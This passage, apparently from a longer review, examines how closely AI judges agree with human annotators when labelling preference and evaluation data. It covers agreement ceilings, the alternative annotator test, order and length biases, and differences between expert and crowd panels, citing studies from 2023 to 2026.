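Size seems to matter less among newer models that already judge well. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 AI judges on 1,994 items, each with three human annotations. The average kappa between people was 0.801, and 27 judges came close enough for the study to place them in its top tier. GPT-4.5 scored 0.806 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.792. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, at 0.765, did slightly better than the much larger gpt-oss-120b, at 0.756. This comparison includes only judges that passed the study's thresholds,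 so weak small models would be missing from it.

### Agreement across twenty tasks

The three early studies covered chat and summaries. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested how far such results apply to other tasks by running 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets of human judgments. The tasks range from grammar and translation to toxicity and recipe quality. Most involve choosing a category or giving a rating, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference labels.

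GPT-4o had an average kappa of 0.28 on categories and an average rank correlation of 0.50 on ratings. (A rank correlation is 1 when two annotators put all items in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.) No other model in the main comparison had a higher average on either measure. GPT-4o's agreement with humans varied greatly between tasks. Its kappa was 0.84 when judging whether responses followed ordinary instructions, but 0.58 on a companion set designed to mislead judges. On one set of safety judgments about chatbot conversations, its kappa was −0.24.

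Some of the low safety scores reflect refusals, because Bavaresco and colleagues substituted a random label when a model declined to give a judgment. But random labels pull kappa towards zero, so they do not explain a negative score.

Where the researchers had several human judgments per item, they estimated an upper limit on agreement by comparing single annotators with the group's combined judgment. GPT-4o exceeded this limit for recipes (0.78 against 0.65) and nearly reached it for the factual consistency of summaries (0.72 against 0.74). It was well below the limit for English-to-German translations from 2020 (0.63 against 0.81) and even further below it for ratings of small talk between people with invented personas (0.22 against 0.61). The limit may be somewhat too high, because the combined judgment seems to have included each annotator's own, but this would not explain a gap as wide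 as the one for small talk.

GPT-4o did badly on the small talk even though annotators agreed well with each other about it, so disagreement among people does not explain the pattern either. A high agreement rate on one task is therefore weak evidence of a high rate on another, and Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking an AI judge against people on each new task before using it.

### Judges of 2025 and 2026

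Recent judges do not obviously agree with humans more often on pairwise comparisons than GPT-4 did in 2023, though they are far more capable. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, asked experts in the relevant occupations to compare pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. A comparison took more than an hour on average. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an AI model trained to imitate their choices agreed with them 66% of the time. *DSArena* (2026) used 500 user votes to compare AI systems for data analysis. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro agreed with 66 to 67% of the votes.

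These rates are close to AlpacaFarm's 65%, but judges may still have improved, because the responses have also become better and harder to tell apart. Only comparisons of human and AI annotators on the same items can separate the two effects.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human yes-or-no labels for whether chatbots broke rules against harmful social behaviour, such as flattering users or claiming human experiences. In a first check on 90 responses, two people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them 86.7% of the time. In a second check on 180 responses, 20 for each of nine rules, people agreed with each other 86.7% of the time, and Claude agreed with them 82.2% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 agreed with people less often than Claude did.

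In the second check, the three AI judges agreed with people about flattery only 65 to 70% of the time, while people agreed with each other 90% of the time. On expressions of emotion, Claude agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other (92.5% against 85%). The rate of agreement between people on each rule comes from just 20 responses, so small differences mean little, but the gap on flattery is large and appears for all three judges.

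Precise criteria raise agreement both between people and between people and AI judges. *MKA* (2026), which tests AI agents on professional tasks, breaks each task into pass-or-fail criteria. People agreed with each other on 99.8% of verdicts, and an AI judge agreed with people on 96.2%. As the paper notes, the AI reached 96.4% of the human ceiling, but it disagreed with a person on 3.8% of verdicts, compared with 0.2% for a second person. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) used detailed marking schemes for business cases, but agreement was much lower because graders could give partial credit. Two people's scores were within ten percentage points of each other 46.7% of the time, compared with 40% for a person and the AI grader. The AI was also 6.4 points more lenient on average.

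| Study | AI judge | Judgment | Human–human | Human–AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Model trained for grading | Better of two pieces of work | 71% | 66% |
| Huang and colleagues, second check | Claude Opus 4.6 | Rule broken or not | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| Huang and colleagues, second check | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Rule broken or not | 86.7% | 79.4% |
| Huang and colleagues, second check | GPT-5.4 | Rule broken or not | 86.7% | 71.7% |
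| *MKA* | AI agent | Criterion passed or failed | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Automated grader | Scores within ten points | 46.7% | 40% |

In every row, people agreed with one another more often than the AI agreed with them, usually by about 4 to 7 points. Only the first row covers preferences between two responses, and chance could partly explain the smaller gaps. Still, together the studies suggest that AI judges often fall just short of the human agreement rate on the same items.

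### Individuals and averages

Some reports of parity depend on comparing an AI's ratings with the average of several people's ratings, which is easier to match than one person's. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in three software benchmarks. In one of them, six people rated how well programmers' notes explained the reasons for 400 changes to code. GPT-4 seemed to do better than the people because its ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 with the median human rating, while the six people had an alpha of 0.69 with one another.

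He and colleagues then gave people the same advantage by comparing each person with the median of the other five. This raised the human alpha to 0.78, slightly above GPT-4's. On all three benchmarks, the best judge from each original study scored below this fairer human baseline overall, although the difference on one benchmark was not statistically significant.

They also tested newer models. On the same notes, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each scored 0.60 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.64, all well below GPT-4's 0.75. Across nine comparisons, no newer judge beat the original judge more than four times. The test put the newer models at some disadvantage, because they had to use the prompt that the original researchers had chosen with GPT-4 as the best of several combinations. Even so, greater general ability did not guarantee closer agreement with people.

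Averaging the AI judges' scores as well can make the comparison even harder to interpret. In *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), three professional linguists and three small AI judges scored 300 sentences from 1 to 5 for how well their meaning had survived translation into another language and back. The average AI score had a correlation of 0.78 with the average human score. *M-GATE* compares this with the correlation of about 0.71 between individual linguists and concludes that the AI panel is a reliable stand-in for human consensus.

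A single AI judge and a single linguist had a correlation of about 0.65, compared with 0.71 between two linguists. The AI panel's average had a correlation of 0.78 with the average of the three linguists. That is good enough for many purposes, but a second panel of three linguists would probably have matched the first more closely, since the Spearman–Brown formula for averaged ratings predicts a correlation of about 0.88 between two such panels. The AI judges agreed strongly with one another, at about 0.83, so they often differed from the linguists in the same ways.

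Arena, the platform that grew out of Chatbot Arena, provides some evidence that better agreement is possible on chat preferences too. It trained a reward model on millions of its users' votes and reports that the model predicts human preferences 8 to 10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Arena is describing its own product, and its users' tastes may differ from other people's. But no reward model could have beaten the AI judges by that much if their only errors had come from randomness in people's votes.

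## Does matching the human agreement rate show that AI labels are as good?

Matching the human agreement rate is weak evidence that an AI judge's labels are as good as people's. If people often disagree, the rate is easy to match, and a judge can exceed it just by being more consistent than a person. The rate also counts all errors equally, so it can't show whether a judge's errors are random or systematic.

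### The highest possible agreement rate

When people disagree about which of two responses is better, no judge can agree with all of them. Suppose a share q of people prefer the more popular response. Two people chosen at random then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², as with the noisy annotators described earlier. A judge that always picks the more popular response agrees with a random person with probability q, the highest rate any judge can reach. If 80% of people prefer the short answer about stale bread, two people agree 68% of the time, but that judge agrees with a person 80% of the time.

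Across a whole dataset, q varies from pair to pair. The human agreement rate, h, is then the average of q² + (1 − q)², and the best possible judge's rate is the average of q. Knowing h gives only a range for that best rate:

h ≤ best possible rate ≤ (1 + √(2h − 1)) / 2

The best rate is at the top of the range if every pair divides people in the same proportion, and at the bottom if people are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest. In that second case, the best judge has no advantage over a second person, because both match the first person on all the unanimous pairs and on half of the others, on average.

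The best judge reaches between 73% and 84% when h is 73%, about the rate for OpenAI's summaries, and between 81% and 89% when h is 81%, as on MT-Bench without ties. An h of 81% could mean that 89% of people favour the same response on every pair, or that people are unanimous on 62% of pairs and evenly split on the other 38%. A researcher needs several labels per pair to tell which.

GPT-4's 85% agreement with the MT-Bench raters falls inside that range, although the comparison is approximate because Zheng and colleagues filtered the two sets of comparisons differently. A judge can score this well without any knowledge beyond the raters' own. Each rater sometimes misses a detail or has an unusual taste, and a judge that gives the typical answer every time avoids both. This consistency helps developers who want labels that reflect typical opinion, but the typical opinion can still be wrong.

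Ratings on a scale have a similar limit. A judge's correlation with the average of several raters cannot exceed the square root of that average's reliability. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) applies this result to summaries.

### When people barely agree, and when they nearly always do

When people often disagree with each other, an AI judge can easily match their agreement rate. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to judge which of two arguments for banning single-use plastics was more persuasive. To check the judge, they recruited 288 people through Prolific. Each person compared 10 pairs from a pool of 50 and had to choose one argument from each. Two people agreed on only 56.0% of pairs, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.118. GPT-5-mini picked the majority's choice on 72.0%, and the researchers concluded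 that the judge was well aligned with human judgment on this topic.

The 72% is the judge's agreement with the majority, so it isn't directly comparable with the 56%, which is agreement between individuals. If every pair divided people in the same proportion, 56% agreement would mean that 67% of people favoured the more popular argument. A single person would then match the majority 67% of the time, and the judge would match a single person about 58% of the time. The judge is slightly ahead of a person on both measures, but with only 50 pairs the 72% has a standard error of about 6 points, so the lead could be due to chance. On a task like this one, a judge can match the human agreement rate and still be only a little better than a coin toss at predicting any one person's choice.

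The human agreement rate is harder to match when people agree closely, and some AI judges fall far short of it. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. The average correlation between two people was 0.967, which is unusually high for independent scores on such a fine scale. Two AI judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average human score. Disagreement among people cannot explain a gap that wide. But both judges are small models from 2024, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence of how a leading model would judge modern chat responses.

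Stronger judges came much closer to human agreement in a study of database entries. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) each scored 102 pairs of entries on whether both referred to the same thing, and the kappa between them was 0.902. Against the average of their two scores, kappa was 0.743 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.812 for GPT-4o and 0.871 for Claude Opus 4.7. Comparing a judge with an average inflates its kappa, so the true gap between Claude and the humans may be wider than 0.03, but 102 pairs are too few to measure a gap of that size.

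Recent frontier models can still fall well short of human agreement on tasks where people agree closely. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 20 datasets. They took three human labels per item, replaced one with an AI label and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha. On a dataset named Loneliness, three people had an alpha of 0.90. With an AI label, alpha fell to 0.57 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.38 for GPT-5.6 Terra and between 0.18 and 0.61 across the 11 judges. These figures understate the gap between the AI judges and people because one of the three comparisons in each group is still between two people. Even the best judge's alpha with a person was probably only about 0.46.

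The same models did well on another task where people mostly agreed, judging sentiment in restaurant reviews. The human alpha was 0.72, and adding any of the 11 judges raised it to between 0.77 and 0.79. High human agreement does not predict whether a judge will succeed, but a judge's success is more informative when human agreement is high.

### Errors that repeat

Two annotators can have the same accuracy and still be worth different amounts. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and a person and an AI judge each choose it 80% of the time. If three people make their mistakes independently, the majority is right on

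0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90%

of pairs. The majority of nine people is right on 98%. An AI judge that makes the same mistakes every time is still right on only 80%, however often a developer asks it. A test that compares one label from each would rate the person and the judge as equals.

Developers usually collect one label per pair instead of taking votes, but whether labeling mistakes are independent still matters, because a reward model averages out only independent mistakes.

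Tiwari's two judges show how repeatable AI errors can be. Each judge scored every answer three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%, so asking either judge again would have added almost no information. LLaMA was the more consistent judge, but its scores were off by 27.7 points on average, compared with 18.6 for Qwen's.

Asking a different model helps only if it makes different errors. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.531 with each other, more strongly than either judge's scores did with the human scores. If the judges had shared only what each shared with people, that correlation would have been about 0.09. Most of their agreement therefore came from something that the human scores did not reflect.

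Omar and colleagues found that taking a majority vote across different prompts to the same model helped slightly. AI judges then qualified as replacements for a human annotator in 83 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, up from 75 with a plain prompt.

### Order, length and self-preference

Order bias is the easiest to measure, because a researcher only has to swap the responses and ask again. In Lee and colleagues' test on summaries, the middle-sized PaLM 2 chose the same position after the swap for 21% of pairs, compared with 18% for the largest version and 56% for the smallest. Zheng and colleagues ran a harder test, deliberately making the two answers to each question similar by taking both from the same model. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, or 77.5% when the prompt included solved examples.

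Position bias harms training data less than one might expect from these rates. If a developer shuffles the responses, a judge that favours the first one will favour good and bad responses equally often. This adds noise to the labels, which lowers their accuracy but does not train the reward model to prefer any particular kind of response.

A reward model trained on labels that favor longer answers learns that preference, because length is a property of the response itself. Zheng and colleagues padded answers that contained lists with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded version 91% of the time, but GPT-4 only 9%. A judge that resists such crude padding may still mildly prefer longer answers.

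Two measurements from 2026 found only small effects of length. Narayanan found that a Qwen2.5 judge's scores for summaries did track length. However, differences between the systems that wrote the summaries explained 39.5% of the variation in scores, and still explained 36.9% after the effect of length was removed. In Tiwari's data, the correlation between length and score was 0.09 for LLaMA and −0.11 for Qwen, but the answers averaged only 130 characters, so these results don't show how a judge treats answers several paragraphs long.

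Evidence that judges favour their own outputs was weaker in the early studies. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 points higher than people did, and Claude gave its own a win rate about 25 points higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. Zheng and colleagues thought the data too limited to settle the question, partly because the judges also favoured some other models. Self-preference matters most when a dataset mixes responses from several models and one of them is the judge. When both responses come from the same policy, as they often do in training, neither is the judge's own, though the judge could still favour the one that sounds more like its own writing.

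Some biases do not affect which of two responses a judge prefers. Tiwari's judges scored answers higher than people did, by an average of 23.0 points (LLaMA) and 9.5 points (Qwen), but this leniency would not change a judge's preference if it raised both responses' scores equally.

Judges can also follow a verdict they see in the prompt. In most of Ravideshik and Kejriwal's experiments, the judges saw a matching system's decision and scored whether it was correct. Reversing that decision, with everything else unchanged, moved the score by more than 2 points out of 10 for 53% to 99% of pairs. A good judge's score should also change when a correct decision is reversed, so the direction of the change is more informative. The researchers estimated that if a judge followed the evidence, its scores would move towards the new decision for at most about half of pairs. On one dataset of near-identical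 names, with a minimal prompt, all three judges' scores moved towards the new decision for 70 to 80% of pairs. A developer who uses an AI judge to check existing human labels would be wise to hide those labels from it.

### People share biases too

Human annotators also share biases, so it is too generous to treat them as independent and only the AI judge as repetitive. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive generated responses sounded and found that annotators noticed fewer of the factual errors in assertive ones. They also found that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy. In Tiwari's data, people gave slightly higher scores to longer answers, and the correlation of 0.16 was stronger than for either AI judge.

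Shared biases limit how much extra annotators can improve accuracy. Suppose again that each person is wrong on 20% of pairs, but half of those errors come from pairs that mislead everyone. The majority of three people is then right on about 87% of pairs, compared with 90% if their errors were independent, and adding more people can't raise accuracy above 90%.

This problem may still be worse with an AI judge than with a human workforce. OpenAI split its labelling among about 40 contractors, whose individual quirks could partly cancel out. When a developer uses one AI judge for a whole dataset, the same quirks affect every label.

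But an AI judge's biases are easier to find and correct than people's. A researcher can show a judge thousands of pairs of responses twice, changing only the order or the length. Doing this with people would be slow and expensive, and they might remember the first version. Averaging over both orders removes most of the effect of position. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects for length by fitting a statistical model to a judge's verdicts and estimating what the judge would have preferred if the responses had been equally long. This raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of chat models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction works on rankings of models, and applying it to individual labels would take further work.

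Such corrections only work for biases that someone has thought to look for. The agreement rate does little to reveal other biases when human annotators share them. If most annotators wrongly prefer the long answer about bread, an AI judge that makes the same mistake will agree with them more often than one that judges the chemistry correctly.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replaced comparing two agreement rates with a statistical test of whether an AI judge could replace a person. The five-step test needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

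1. Set one person aside. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the AI judge, and the share who gave the same label as the person set aside.
2. Count the items on which the judge's share was at least as high as the person's. Expressed as a proportion, this is the judge's advantage probability. Then count the items on which the person's share was at least as high as the judge's. Items on which they tied count for both.
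3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's proportion, because AI labels cost less. The researchers suggest 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled annotators and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's proportion is significantly higher than the person's reduced one. If so, the judge beats that person.
5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

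In an invented example with 100 pairs, the judge and the person set aside choose the same response on 70. The judge sides with more of the remaining people on 12 pairs, and the person does so on 18. The judge therefore matches the remaining people at least as well as the person does on 82% of pairs, and the person matches them at least as well as the judge does on 88%. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge beats the person (p ≈ 0.006 before the correction), even though the person was closer to the group more often. With an allowance of 0.1 it does not (p ≈ 0.23), because 100 pairs are too few to establish that the judge's true deficit, 6 points in this sample, is under 10 points.

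The choice of allowance also mattered a great deal in practice. When Calderon and colleagues tried a range of values with four models, the models failed on almost every dataset below 0.05 and passed on almost every one above 0.3. A pass therefore means that the judge is good enough given how much loss the researcher was willing to accept. The suggested allowance is largest for experts, which makes economic sense because their labels are the most expensive, but a judge that passes against experts may still be noticeably worse than they are.

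Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some choice of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the source of the best-known claim that an AI judge agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of MT-Bench items but did not significantly beat any of the three experts. This is not strong evidence against the original claim, because the sample had only 120 items with an average of two labels each. Setting one person aside often left just one other to compare with. Calderon and colleagues also note that a judge is less likely to pass when annotators disagree, because the comparison becomes noisier.

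An AI judge can fail for a reason that is easy to fix. When scoring summaries for factual consistency, the experts gave the top score 89% of the time, while most of the AI judges gave it about 30% of the time. With a plain prompt, no model passed on the summaries as a whole. After the researchers added four solved examples, the judges' scores moved closer to the experts' pattern, and two models passed.

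Bamberger and colleagues reported an advantage probability of 84.1% for GPT-5-mini's judgments of persuasiveness, which is much less impressive than it looks because this measure counts ties in the judge's favour. If people were split in the same proportion on every pair, a second person would have scored about 78% and a coin toss about 66%. The judge probably did a little better than a person, as its agreement with the majority also suggests.

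The test also takes the group's opinion as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the labels are categories, the best possible judge under this test always predicts the majority vote, so a judge loses points when it is right and the majority is wrong. A judge can also pass because the researcher compared it with careless annotators, so they recommend always reporting how often the human annotators agreed with each other.

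### A version for preference data

Few preference datasets meet the test's requirement that the same people label every item, because the work is usually split among many crowdworkers who each label a few pairs. Omar and colleagues, who include all three people who created the original test, designed a version without this requirement. They repeatedly draw a random sample of items with three human labels for each, replace one of the three with the AI label, and compare the alpha of the mixed group with that of the human group. The judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10% in at least 95% of the samples.

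For example, the human alpha for MultiPref, the chat preference dataset with four labels per pair, was 0.28. Disagreement was therefore 0.72, so the test allows alpha to fall by about 0.07. When the judges explained their reasoning first, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33 and GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24. Both changes are within the allowance on average, but a judge must also stay within it consistently to pass. On this evidence, the best 2026 judges reproduce the shared part of people's chat preferences about as well as another annotator would. However, that shared part is small, and with an alpha of only 0.28 the test could miss many errors.

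Across all 20 datasets, which also covered images, audio and video, judges that explained their reasoning passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations. When Omar and colleagues counted each judge's best prompt on each dataset, the number rose to 95, but choosing the prompt after seeing the results makes passing easier. The dataset mattered more than the judge. Every judge passed on the restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets, including Loneliness and one on persuasion.

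Most of the preference datasets for images, video and speech had human alphas below 0.2, and some were close to zero. A pass means little at such low levels of agreement, because in simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass when the human alpha fell below 0.1, though it never passed above that level. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

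The researchers checked the test against known answers using CIFAR-10H, a collection of small photographs with correct labels. People identified these photographs with 94% accuracy on average. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are usually right. Preference data has no list of correct answers, and the researchers acknowledge that the test cannot detect errors that the AI shares with people.

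### Uncertain pairs and pairs with two good answers

A single agreement rate combines pairs that people find easy with pairs they disagree on. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, argue that this can hide an AI judge's errors, and recommend reporting results separately by how certain people were. They found that the usual comparison overstates how well the judge does on items people are uncertain about.

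An invented example shows why. On clear pairs, 95% of people prefer the same response, and the judge picks that response 85% of the time. On the remaining pairs, people split evenly, so nobody can predict a person's choice better than chance.

| Share of pairs that split people evenly | Human–human agreement | Human–AI agreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 81.5% | 9 points |
| Half | 70.3% | 65.8% | 4.5 points |
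| Four in five | 58.1% | 56.3% | 1.8 points |

The judge is equally bad at clear pairs in every row, but its overall deficit shrinks as the share of pairs that nobody could get right increases. In the last row, a study would need several thousand pairs to distinguish the judge from a person. A study using only clear pairs would find the 9-point gap with a few hundred. But identifying the clear pairs requires several human labels for each pair, and many preference datasets have only one.

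Split opinions can be misleading if people think both responses are acceptable, because annotators who must choose one may show only how they break ties. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studied items that have more than one correct rating. It compared making annotators choose a single answer with letting them mark every answer they consider acceptable.

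Suppose that in 100 pairs, people agree on the better response in 60 and think either response is fine in the other 40. When forced to choose in those 40, they pick the longer response 80% of the time. Judge A always picks the longer response in the 40 pairs and gets 51 of the 60 clear pairs right. Judge B picks at random in the 40 and gets 57 of the 60 right. B therefore gives an acceptable verdict on 97 pairs and A on 91. But if people are forced to choose in every pair, A agrees with them on about 83 pairs and B on about 77, so the agreement rate makes A look better.

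Guerdan and colleagues found that this kind of mistake led common validation methods to select a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by their own method, which accounts for multiple acceptable ratings. Preference datasets can lead to the same mistake when annotators can't choose a tie. In Anthropic's data on harm, crowdworkers had to pick a response even when both were bad, so an AI judge that picked the other one would have a lower agreement rate even though its choice was no worse.

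## Does the answer depend on which people the AI is compared with?

An AI judge can agree fairly well with one group of people and hardly at all with another, even when both groups have rated the same texts. Narayanan found an extreme case in SummEval, a public collection of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Scores from the AI judge, a 2024 open model called Qwen2.5-32B, correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings across the four qualities, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

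### Reliable ratings that measure something else

The crowdworkers agreed with one another, which careless raters rarely do, so carelessness doesn't explain the gap. One crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. A weak judge doesn't explain the gap either. Going from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to one 64 times its size raised the average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers never rose above about 0.05. The experts' average ratings also predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did.

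Ratings are reliable if raters agree with one another, and valid if they measure what the researcher meant to measure. If five people are told to rate the answers about stale bread for accuracy, but they all rate friendliness instead and agree with one another, their ratings are reliable but not valid.

The usual statistical correction for noisy ratings accounts only for reliability, so it cannot show that the experts and crowdworkers measured different things. It estimates how well a judge would match perfectly reliable ratings by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the panel's reliability. For coherence, both panels were reliable, at 0.79 for the experts' average and 0.83 for the crowdworkers'. The correction raises the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64, and with the crowdworkers from 0.030 to 0.033.

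Researchers use SummEval to compare summarisation systems, so Narayanan checked how much of the variation in ratings came from differences between the 16 systems. It was 18 to 34% for the experts but about 1% for the crowdworkers, which is what chance alone would produce. The article being summarised explained 11 to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, compared with about 6% by chance. Most of the crowdworkers' agreement with each other remains unexplained.

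One possibility is that the crowdworkers' ratings were attached to the wrong summaries of the right articles. The ratings would then still agree with one another and vary by article, but they would show no differences between systems and almost no link to the experts' ratings. Narayanan verified the data partly by reproducing published values of Krippendorff's alpha, which this mix-up would not change. This is speculation, but it fits the results well enough to be worth ruling out.

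The two panels also followed different procedures. The experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second, which helped raise their alpha from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowdworkers rated once, without seeing others' scores. The study therefore can't separate the effect of expertise from that of procedure, and Narayanan does not argue that either panel was right. The study also covers only one dataset, one family of models and one prompt template, so it shows that the choice of panel can decide the result, but not how often it does. That would be hard to find out with existing datasets, because of the 13 resources that Narayanan examined, only SummEval met every requirement for this check on individual items. The safety dataset DICES also has separate panels that rated every item, but all its responses came from one model, so it can't be used to test whether a panel distinguishes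 between systems.

### Crowdworkers and trained annotators

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) tested classification rather than preferences, though people often cite it in support of AI preference labels. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and MTurk workers the same instructions for sorting tweets and news articles into categories. One task was to decide whether a tweet was about content moderation, and another was to identify its stance on an American internet law. Political science students trained by the researchers provided the correct answers. On average, GPT-3.5 matched the students' answers about 25 percentage points more often than the crowdworkers did.

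The students' labels were the answer key, so the study doesn't show that GPT-3.5 was as good as the students. The researchers also measured accuracy only on texts where two students had agreed, which removes the most doubtful cases. They report that two runs of GPT-3.5 agreed with each other 91 to 97% of the time, compared with 79% for two students and 56% for two crowdworkers. But agreement between runs only measures how repeatable the model's answers are, and a program that called every tweet relevant would agree with itself 100% of the time.

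The crowdworkers' 56% is a low figure to beat, even though the researchers accepted only workers with Amazon's "Masters" status and an approval rate above 90%. The result is good evidence that GPT-3.5 applied written definitions better than these workers did, but preference labels usually aren't based on such definitions.

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, studied a task closer to preference labelling. They scored chat responses on whether they support users' control over their own lives, for example by asking what an unclear request means or by declining to make a major decision for someone. In a check against human grades, 468 people from Prolific and OpenAI's o3 graded the same 900 responses, with about five people per response. The alpha was 0.583 between o3 and the average human score, and 0.320 between one person and the average of the others.

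o3 predicted the crowd's average opinion better than a member of the crowd did. Individual crowdworkers' scores were so noisy that a consistent judge could do this without special insight. When the researchers read disagreements between o3 and the crowdworkers, they tended to side with o3, and they suggest that the crowdworkers may have lacked knowledge or time. But the researchers had also written the marking scheme, and a judge that follows a scheme closely will tend to give scores that its writers agree with. The researchers do not treat the crowdworkers' scores as correct, and they recommend repeating the comparison with specialists, such as teachers for the part about learning.

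Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, had pairs of chat responses judged by in-house annotators with several rounds of training and by untrained people hired from the general public. On 209 pairs, the two groups gave the same verdict (first better, second better or equal) 70% of the time. Without ties, the reported agreement is 77%.

The pairs used to calculate the 77% still seem to include some that one group called equal, because the groups made opposite choices on only 6.5% of the pairs counted. Where both groups picked a winner, they must have picked the same one about 92% of the time. Training seems to have affected whether annotators saw a difference much more than which response they preferred.

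Yan and colleagues then had GPT-4 label 85 pairs, chosen mainly because the two groups had disagreed about them. GPT-4 matched the trained annotators on 64% and the public on 44%. Yan and colleagues compare the 64% with the earlier 70% to argue that AI labels agree with experts less than human labels do. That comparison is unfair to GPT-4, because the 70% comes from a general set of pairs and the 64% from mostly disputed ones. On the disputed pairs, GPT-4 probably agreed with the trained annotators much more often than the public did.

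### Dietitians and psychologists

On MT-Bench, where most raters were graduate students, GPT-4 agreed with the raters as often as they agreed with one another, but it did worse with specialists. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 to 25 questions in its own field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time, while the dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time. For the psychologists, the figures were 60% and 72%. The researchers then gave each field's pairs to ten people from Prolific, and GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields.

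The written comments suggest why. One psychologist called a response harmful because it used a few vague symptoms to tell the user what condition they probably had. A dietitian wanted a response about diabetes to warn more strongly about the ketogenic diet. In its explanations, GPT-4 tended to miss problems like these and often treated a more detailed answer as clearer. The specialists preferred short answers that a worried client could follow, and some psychologists thought that too much information could do harm.

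The study is small. All of GPT-4's overall agreement rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests that the researchers calculated them from 25 questions per field instead of 250 individual votes. If so, the standard error on the 64% would be about 10 points. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the specialists by 4 points in each field, which would be one question. The researchers report a highly significant difference between lay people and specialists (p < 0.0001), but a p-value that small would require treating ten people's votes on the same question as independent.

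A group's overall verdict is easier to match than one person's, so if GPT-4's rates are based on each group's overall verdict, the gap between GPT-4 and a specialist is also wider than reported. I trust the direction of the result, which is the same in both fields, more than its size.

| Study | AI judge | Agreement with less specialised people | Agreement with trained or specialist people |
|---|---|---|---|
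| Narayanan, average correlation | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.04 (crowdworkers) | 0.55 (summary experts) |
| Yan and colleagues, disputed pairs | GPT-4 | 44% (general public) | 64% (trained annotators) |
| Szymanski and colleagues, dietetics | GPT-4 | 80% (Prolific) | 64% (dietitians) |
| Szymanski and colleagues, mental health | GPT-4 | 80% (Prolific) | 60% (psychologists) |

AI judges therefore agree more with ordinary people in some cases and more with experts in others. Bavaresco and colleagues also concluded from their 20 datasets that agreement depends on how expert the human judges are. A plausible reason for the reversal in the table is that trained annotators mostly learn to read carefully and apply stated criteria, which language models do well. The dietitians and psychologists also drew on years of seeing how clients react to advice, and GPT-4's explanations showed little sign of that experience.

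### Doctors

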